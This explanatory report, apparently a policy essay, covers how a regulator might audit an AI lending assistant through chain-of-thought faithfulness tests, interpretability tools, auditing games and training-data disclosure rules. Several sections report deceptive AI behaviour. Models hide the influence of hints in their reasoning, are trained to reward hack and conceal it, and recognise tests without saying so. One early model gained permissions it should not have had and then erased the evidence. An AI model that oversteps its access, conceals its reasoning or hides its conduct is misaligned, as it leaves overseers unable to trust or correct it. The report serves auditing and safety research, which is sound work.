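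Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could let firms use a complex model that falls short of the explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and supervisors would consider how risky the use is. In return, the firm would keep monitoring the outputs and frequently test whether they stay consistent, with outsiders doing some of the testing. It might also need stronger data governance, more human oversight and circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme situations. If a failure could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank should be ready to quickly stop using the model. For models that calculate regulatory capital, the funds that a bank must hold against losses, supervisors could allow their use only for certain kinds of risk or set a stricter minimum for the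 result.

This trade-off seems sensible for a neural network that scores credit applications, because the bank can show on thousands of past loans that it catches more defaulters than a simple scorecard. The lending assistant would struggle to qualify, because no version stays in use long enough for the bank to show that it performs better. It is also not clear that its explainability gap is limited. The authors suggest that language models may have to be confined to low-risk activities because firms don't know how they were trained. The bank could still adopt the proposed safeguards, including consistency tests, which don't require anyone to understand the model.

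### Checking the reasons that a model writes

Before giving a final answer, such as the assistant's paragraph of reasons, many language models produce a chain of thought, a passage of working that can run to thousands of words. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that an appealing explanation may not reflect the process that produced the output, so a chain of thought may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its decision. An explanation is faithful only if it describes the actual causes of the output.

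Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a cause, because they otherwise have no ground truth to check an explanation against. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asks a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, Young counts the hint as having influenced it, and a second model judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%.

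Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that rate for the company's own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They tested it and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata and information from unauthorised access. Young, the source of these figures, gives DeepSeek-R1's rate as 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outcomes improved faithfulness a little before the gains levelled off. When such training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

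Young's own study covered 12 models with downloadable weights and 10,276 answers that hints had changed. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rates therefore depend on the test as well as the model.

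The measured rate also depends on how the answers are judged. Young applied two automated methods to the same answers. The stricter one, which checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave a rate of 69.7% overall and 53.9% for hints about a professor's opinion. The looser one, which counted certain keywords as enough, gave 82.6% and 97.3%. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but then presents the answer as independently derived could pass the looser test and fail the stricter one.

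Another of Young's comparisons is more worrying for the bank. A rough keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. A loan officer who reads only the assistant's final answer may therefore miss an influence that is plain in the chain of thought, so an auditor should ask for both.

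The most recent results cover stronger models. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each could already answer correctly. They measured how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the hinted answer without the hint. When the hint simply stated the answer, the difference was positive for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

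Dhoot and colleagues also tried hints that the model had to calculate. One gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. X is then 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C. Most models' rate of following a hint without disclosing it fell close to zero with these hints. When Claude Opus 4.8 followed them, its chain of thought nearly always showed the calculation. The researchers think this is because a model often can't do the arithmetic without writing out the steps, but they can't rule out that models are less inclined to follow a hint once they have to reason about it.

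If the same holds in lending, the assistant's chain of thought should be more trustworthy on a multi-step cash-flow calculation than on the influence of a postcode or surname, which requires no calculation. A regulator checking for discrimination most needs to know about that influence.

A model's faithfulness can also change with further training. Dhoot and colleagues ran the simple test on successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developer publishes them. After fine-tuning on worked examples, the reasoning left out the hint in 43% of the cases where the model followed it, corrected for chance. After the next stage, training on preferences between pairs of answers, the figure was 57%. This is only one family of models, but the bank has reason not to rely on a faithfulness rate that the developer measured before the vendor's fine-tuning.

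In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without artificial hints. They looked for inconsistencies, such as a model that gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. Models trained to reason did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

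In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. They call these imperfect measures, but expect models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute also reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

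### When an explanation counts as audit evidence

An auditor can use an explanation as evidence if it correctly predicts how changing the input affects the output, stays much the same when the system runs again, and has a known error rate. None of this requires the auditor to understand the model's weights.

Suppose the assistant wrote in March that it recommended refusing the bakery because the firm's cash reserves fell below the bank's threshold. Suppose also that the developer kept the March version and the bank logged the full configuration. The auditor runs three forms of the application 200 times each, changing the relevant detail everywhere it appears, including in the bank statements. The results are invented:

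| Form of the application | Refusals in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 160 (80%) |
| Cash reserves raised above the threshold | 150 (75%) |
| Postcode changed to a neighbouring district | 40 (20%) |

If low reserves had been the main cause, raising them should have cut refusals sharply. Refusals fell by 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance, since the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. Changing the postcode cut refusals by 60 points, which is too large a fall to be easily explained by chance. The stated reason, low reserves, therefore fails the test, though it may still be a sound justification for the refusal.

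The assistant's explanation gave the auditor no reason to test the postcode. Auditors have to think of possible causes before they can test them, and they may miss the real one. They might find candidates by running SHAP on parts of the application or inspecting the model's activations.

Even this result does not prove that the postcode caused the refusal in March, because the assistant also refused 20% of the applications from the other district. The auditor can say that the postcode quadrupled the chance of refusal. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of hints in the same way, using 200 to 500 runs of each question on three small models. On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same factor whether that answer had been unlikely or fairly likely beforehand. If the factor were 3, a 25% chance would become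 50%, and a 50% chance would become 75%. A hint attributed to the user's dog had about as much effect as one attributed to a friend. In two of the models, a hint still had a substantial effect when the question included a statement that the hint's source was never right. One run with the hint and one without would show little of this.

Next, the auditor reads the reasons in all 160 refusals of the original application. If 90 list cash reserves first, 50 list seasonal income first and 20 list something else, the explanation the owner received depended partly on chance. Language models can be inconsistent in this way. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked models to score the importance of various predictors. Agreement between the resulting rankings averaged between 0.25 and 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical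 rankings every time. Even if the assistant cited cash reserves in every run, that explanation could still be wrong.

To estimate the error rate, the auditor can adapt the hint test to lending by adding a sentence to the covering letters of past applications and collecting 300 cases in which it changes the recommendation. If the written reasons omit the sentence in 90 of them, the omission rate is 30%, with a margin of about 5 points either way. This rate covers only missing causes, so the auditor also needs to know how often the reasons cite a factor that makes little difference, such as the cash reserves. That requires comparing the model's distribution of answers before and after a change to one concept in the question, as one measure in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) does.

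An error rate for explanations applies only to the model version and the kind of cause that the auditor tested. In Young's study, the reasoning acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access, but only 35.5% of the time when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. An error rate measured with sentences in covering letters may therefore be a poor guide to how often explanations leave out the influence of a postcode.

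Suppose the assistant had named the postcode, and its explanation had passed all of these tests. The explanation would be equally faithful whether the developer's training text linked that district with bad debts, the vendor's loan files contained few approvals there, or the bank's policy discouraged lending there. The auditor can check the policy's influence by removing it from the configuration and rerunning the application. But rerunning the March version, however many times, cannot separate the effects of the developer's training from those of the vendor's fine-tuning.

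## What inspecting a model's internals can reveal

The auditor who linked the bakery's refusals to a postcode had to think of the postcode first. With white-box access, an auditor could look for candidate causes inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce a model's outputs. Their methods now work at least partly on commercial language models, and some developers use them when they audit their own models before release.

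A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes an activation for every token, typically a list of thousands of numbers, which later layers use. The list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers work on the assumption that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. For example, an activation partway through the bakery's covering letter might be the sum of a long arrow for "food business" and a short one for "missed payment".

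### Splitting an activation into features

Individual neurons, which each contribute one number at a time, are hard to interpret because they are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). One likely reason is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

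Suppose a toy model uses two neurons to represent three concepts, with "bakery" as the direction (1, 0), "late payment" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "seasonal income" as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three. A late-paying bakery produces (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87). Someone who reads only the first neuron sees 0.5 and cannot tell whether it comes from this combination or from a weak "bakery" signal alone.

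A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Its first half turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths fᵢ, none of them negative and most of them zero. Its second half multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. In the simplest version, training minimises this loss:

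Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a charge for using features, and λ sets the price.

Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions in the toy model. Using "bakery" and "late payment" at strength 1 rebuilds (0.5, 0.87) exactly, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Using "bakery" alone at strength 0.5 leaves an error of 0.87², or about 0.76, and the penalty adds 0.05, so the loss is 0.81. Training therefore favours the correct pair. But if λ is 1, the correct pair has a loss of 2, while using no features has a loss of about 1, so the autoencoder would miss both concepts. Researchers' choice of λ therefore affects what an auditor can see.

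The features also come unlabelled, so a researcher or another language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a label for it. A feature labelled "late payment" might also respond to late trains, so the auditor would have to check what else activates it.

### Tracing one answer through a model

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs to trace this. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the output of the model's neurons from the activations that enter them. Like a sparse autoencoder's, its loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty for active features. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that computes with features.

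For one prompt, the researchers draw a graph with the prompt's tokens at the bottom, the possible next tokens at the top and the active features in between. The weight of each arrow is the strength of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature is active at 4 and its connection to "say Austin" is 0.5 (invented figures), it contributes 2 to "say Austin". These contributions can be added together because the researchers hold the more complicated parts of the computation fixed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so they prune the graph, which typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

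*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence or worked it out in two steps. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also showed a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

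The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it produced words that weren't capitals. Finally, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of experiment as changing the bakery's postcode, except that the researchers changed an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

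If a feature for "risky district" linked the postcode to the refusal in the lending assistant, an auditor could likewise suppress it and count the remaining refusals. But a loan application is far longer than a sentence about Dallas, and the method often fails even on short prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

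Ameisen and colleagues give no single figure for how much of the computation remains unexplained, but they provide some indications. Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts, excluding the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, they make up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The graphs also don't explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. They can show that information about the postcode reached the final answer, but not why the model drew on the postcode instead of the cash-flow statement, which may be what the auditor most wants to know.

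### Looking for a planted secret

Researchers can test whether such tools help auditors by giving a model a secret and asking people who don't know it to investigate. The best-known case is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), as described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective.

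According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The objective caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, and an auditor had to identify that objective to win. Four teams are a small sample, and people can't play again once they know the answer, so later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents.

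These later experiments show how much training data helped the auditors. Anthropic says that an auditor could win the game with earlier interpretability tools, but that those tools worked by helping the auditor trace the odd habits to the data that had implanted them. When the agents had no access to that data, they won less than 3% of the time, even with interpretability tools. The weights contained whatever produced the behaviour, but reading the motive from them was much harder than finding a document that described it. A regulator who obtained the lending assistant's weights without the vendor's loan files would be in a similar position.

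Agents without the data did somewhat better when they used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, finding the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built this tool from two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a short text, and the second uses only that text to produce a reconstruction, ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so a text that leaves out something important should score badly. The versions they evaluated recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

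That loss does not require the text to be true. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool's text might include the name of a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers found that claims recurring over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so they read the texts for themes and check them by other means.

In one of their cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another foreign language. The tool's texts repeatedly described the user as a native speaker of that language, well before the model produced any words in it. This gave the researchers a lead, but they needed the training data to find a fault that the developer could correct. There they found questions that had been translated into English and paired with untranslated answers.

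### Auditing tools in the hands of an auditor

Testing tools on a single planted secret gives little evidence of how they perform in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

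| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The agent writes the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

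The helper was another model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. None of the three best tools requires the auditor to have access to weights or activations.

White-box tools helped on some models but lowered success rates on others. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing. They lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they clearly helped on one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. With them, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. With two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

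A tool can find good evidence without improving the audit, a problem called the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, a model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder returned a strong hint, a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the cheating. Agents also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could have asked the model to continue raw text, they never did. When steering made a model output false confessions, they wasted effort following them.

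A more capable agent or an experienced human auditor might close some of this gap. The agent was a small model, so its success rates are probably not the best possible with these tools. But allowing ten guesses was generous, since a regulator could hardly make ten accusations against a bank because one of them might be right. The models may also have been unusually easy to audit. The researchers planted each behaviour with narrow fine-tuning, which can leave traces that are easier to find than those of a fault that emerged from broad training.

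### Predicting what the model will do

For the bakery's complaint, the regulator needs to know which facts changed the recommendation. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested tools on a problem much like this one. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled fields, using hidden rules that each depended on one to four of the fields. An agent saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict other decisions.

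For the models that had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, reading the explanations worked best, and 81.8% of the agent's predictions were correct. When models had learned to give false explanations, reading them lowered the agent's accuracy to 73.1%, from 75.0% with the decisions alone.

When models had not been trained to explain themselves, sparse autoencoders gave 74.9% and attribution graphs 73.3%, against 75.0% with no tool. Simpler methods did better, and the best reached 79.7%. They use gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if a field changed slightly. Zhong and colleagues think these methods did better because they measured which fields affected the decision, while most of the others mainly reflected which fields were present in the input. Those other methods might show an auditor that the assistant processed the postcode, but not whether the postcode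 affected its decision.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result without planting anything. They looked for odd behaviour in models' answers, mostly to real users' prompts, and changed the prompts to find its causes. In one case, a model wrongly described the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

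They then asked an AI agent to predict whether such a change would alter the behaviour, with or without tools for reading the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) did not improve the predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agent. The tools often revealed both the detail the researchers had changed and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Among the changes that altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included a causal link for only 0.6%.

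The tools are still useful despite this, because an auditor can run the changed prompt and mainly needs help deciding what to change. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge things such as the native language of people who had written essays in English. The model was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. The activations therefore contained information about the writers that the model could not reliably report when asked. If the lending assistant's activations distinguish applicants by first language, a regulator checking for discrimination has good reason to test whether its recommendations do too.

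The advantage may not last, because Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the writers' native languages much more accurately from the essays alone, which leaves less for such a tool to add.

### Whether auditors need to look inside

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because tests can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault. With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, or alter the model's activations to find weaknesses that would be hard to trigger with text. The auditor can then try to locate the source of any fault they find.

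Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur take a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for any audit but leaving open when an auditor needs more. They point out that black-box access carries less risk than deeper access, works on any kind of model and suits AI well because an auditor can query a system repeatedly. They also say that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is harder to accept now that models can often recognise a test.

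Casper and colleagues respond to concerns about leaks and trade secrets by noting that other industries already give inspectors access to sensitive information. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality rules that regulators enforce. An AI auditor could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, or write tests using a mock model and mock data for the developer to run on the real ones. Even if the weights stay on the developer's servers, an auditor could reconstruct them from some intermediate results. The paper therefore proposes a process for ruling on a developer's objections to particular requests.

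The amount of computation these methods require is a harder problem. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. Training a transcoder also takes a lot of computation. Auditors can use the software that Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) for popular models with downloadable weights, but the lending assistant's developer would have to pay to train its own transcoder or let someone else train one.

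*AuditBench* covers only part of what Casper and colleagues want white-box access for, so it doesn't settle the argument in favour of black-box access. It didn't test gradient-based attacks, or fine-tuning a model to bring out dormant abilities. Its best black-box tools also need more than an ordinary chat window. To have a model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation, the auditor must control the formatting that the developer's software normally adds. A developer could grant this control without showing anyone the weights, and a regulator should probably ask for it first.

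### Internal inspection before a release

Anthropic's audits of its own models are the best-documented use of these methods in 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic identified sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking and used them to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts, according to *Section 4b* of an independent online summary of the model's system card (the developer's published report on its testing). In one incident, an early version of the model found a way to gain permissions it should not have had, then removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing report that a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

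The tools can also help detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, and in 16% of cases found signs that the model had identified the situation as a test, although its written output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. *Section 4a* of the same summary reports such signs in about 29% of behavioural audit transcripts for Mythos Preview. Nobody can check these percentages against a known truth, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became less frequent when they rewrote tests to be more realistic, as one would expect if the measure works.

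Internal inspection does not seem to have determined whether the models were released. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because its capabilities had increased so much. For the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Both decisions depended more on what the models could do or had done than on their internals, which seems reasonable while the inspection tools remain this unreliable. It also means a regulator cannot yet point to a release that a developer stopped because of what it found in the activations.

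### Finding something and finding nothing

Casper and colleagues hoped that inspecting a model's internals would provide evidence that a failure is absent, which black-box testing cannot do. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. The auditor trains a classifier to tell conservative from liberal users by the model's activations. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't adapting its answers this way.

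It is hard to establish that no classifier could, because an auditor can try only some classifiers, on some layers. Bazzani and Mossing tested models that researchers had trained to keep a word secret. For six of the words, their basic tool recovered the secret more reliably from an early layer than from the layer they had trained it on, so an auditor who checked only the training layer might have missed the secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders also have unpredictable gaps in the concepts they cover. In an attribution graph, a cause could be hidden in any of the error nodes.

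The detection rates lead to the same conclusion. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that a tool detects it in 15% of them, the top of Anthropic's range, and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Apart from the 15%, these figures are invented. The tool flags 15 models correctly and 9 wrongly, so a flag raises the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 63%. Of the 976 models it doesn't flag, 85 have a hidden objective, so a clean result lowers the chance only from 10% to 8.7%. If the tool detected 58% of the hidden objectives, the chance after a clean result would still be 4.5%.

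Repeating an audit helps only if the tool sometimes uncovers the kind of hidden behavior being investigated. One *AuditBench* model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped the auditing agent discover this.

An auditor can also confirm a positive finding by experiment. If suppressing a "risky district" feature makes most of the bakery's refusals disappear, the auditor has evidence that the feature helps cause them, even without understanding the rest of the model. If the auditor finds no such feature, the bank can't rely on the search as proof that the assistant isn't using the district, because the model may represent that information in a form that the tool doesn't capture.

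## What developers disclose about training data

Suppose the auditor has shown that the bakery's postcode makes a refusal more likely. The bank's regulator then wants to know where that effect came from. One possible source is the developer's training text, so the regulator could ask the developer whether it trained the model on text that links this district with unpaid debts. A developer with good records could search them and answer, but the regulator usually can't find the answer from the developer's public disclosures alone.

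### What a useful record would contain

The regulator needs more than a list of sources. The table shows what a full record might contain for one source, an archive of regional newspapers. The developer and all the figures are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry for the newspaper archive |
|---|---|
| Source | 40 million articles from 600 newspapers, with a list of titles |
| Dates | Published 2005–2024, copied in March 2025 |
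| Licence | Bought from the publisher for AI training |
| Filters | Removed duplicates and articles with a low score from a quality classifier, leaving 26 million |
| Proportion | 0.2% of the filtered text but 0.6% of the training text, because training repeated each article three times |
| Synthetic data | 2 million questions and answers about the articles, written by a named version of an earlier model |
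| Human labelling | 80 contractors rated 50,000 of those answers, following the attached instructions |
| Reasons | The previous model did badly on questions about small towns |

With this entry, the regulator could identify the newspapers that cover the bakery's district and ask the developer to search them. If the classifier filtered out short items about shops opening but kept long court reports about insolvencies, the model learned from a gloomier picture of the district than the newspapers had printed, and training repeated that picture three times. The earlier model may also have added associations of its own when it wrote the questions and answers. The last line shows that the developer chose this source with small towns in mind, so the regulator could fairly ask whether the developer later checked the model's answers about those towns.

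Even if the search found hundreds of articles about bad debts, those articles might not have caused the refusals, but the regulator would know what to test next.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, a group of researchers based mainly at Stanford has scored developers on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. There was no sign of a 2026 edition by early December, so the latest scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

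The fall from 58 partly reflects changes in the indicators and in the companies scored. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from old ones and kept only nine unchanged. They also made several of them stricter. A developer used to earn a point for clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, and now has to list those it specifically optimised for. Two of the newly included companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, scored 26 and 32. But part of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Seven of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted submitted reports, down from 14 of 19.

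Training data is one of the topics companies disclose least about. They earned 31% of the available points for explaining how they acquired their data, and 15% for describing its properties (its size, languages and subject areas, and whether outsiders can access or replicate it). Eight of the 13 scored zero on properties. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Mistral zero on the question about licensed data because the company makes clear that it gives out no information about its training data. None of the 13 disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they reported results on, so a bank can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers.

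Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers that release their weights scored higher on average than those that don't, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The index concludes that openness correlates with transparency but "isn't sufficient for" it. Even AI21 Labs scored 92% on data acquisition but 0% on data properties.

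Even if a developer scored well, the regulator might not get an answer to its question about the district. For each way of acquiring data, the Index covers only the five largest sources, and an archive of regional newspapers might be too small to appear. A developer can also earn a point without disclosing anything if it clearly explains that a contract forbids disclosure. IBM is the most promising case because it got full marks for data properties, including a point for giving outsiders access to the data. If the lending assistant ran on an IBM model, the regulator might be able to have someone search that data for the district.

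### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system they have offered to the public since 2022. The law firm Goodwin lists the twelve categories in Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026):

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
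3. the number of data points, which can be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and for what purpose
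10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection is continuing
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Six of the twelve categories begin with "whether", and a developer can answer most of those with little more than a yes or no. OpenAI's summary covers all twelve but doesn't identify any datasets. OpenAI acknowledged only that some of its data may be under copyright and that some is in the public domain. It listed its sources as publicly available information, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Anthropic's summary explains more and mentions a web crawler, but it doesn't name any datasets either.

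The regulator therefore couldn't learn from OpenAI's summary whether the training data included newspapers, let alone articles about one district. The summary also describes OpenAI's systems together, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), so the regulator couldn't use it to see how the March model differed from the one that replaced it in June.

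AB 2013 also covers companies that substantially change someone else's model, including by fine-tuning. That seems to include the lending assistant's vendor, whose loan files are another possible source of the postcode effect. But the law applies to systems for public use, and only the bank's loan officers use the assistant, so the vendor may not have to publish anything.

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general three days before the law took effect. Its complaint describes training datasets as trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The company argues that the state would be taking its property by forcing it to reveal them, that the law is too vague, and that it compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. California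 replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win (Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026)). The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A brief described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports California, arguing that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that lead companies to disclose accurate information about commercial products. The judges heard the appeal on 18 November, and one asked California's lawyer how far the state's power to demand information extends. As of 28 November they had not published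 a decision, and the law still applied to xAI. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and Bernal has paused the main case, so the constitutional questions may stay open for some time.

To show that trade secrets are safe, California's lawyers stress that the law calls only for high-level descriptions. Even if this defence succeeds, it may make it harder for the state to insist later on detail that a regulator could use.

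### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page document with three sections, which cover general information about the model, the sources of its data, and how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

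The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* states that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so that copyright holders and others with legitimate interests can enforce their rights. Lawmakers probably did not intend the summary for bank supervisors.

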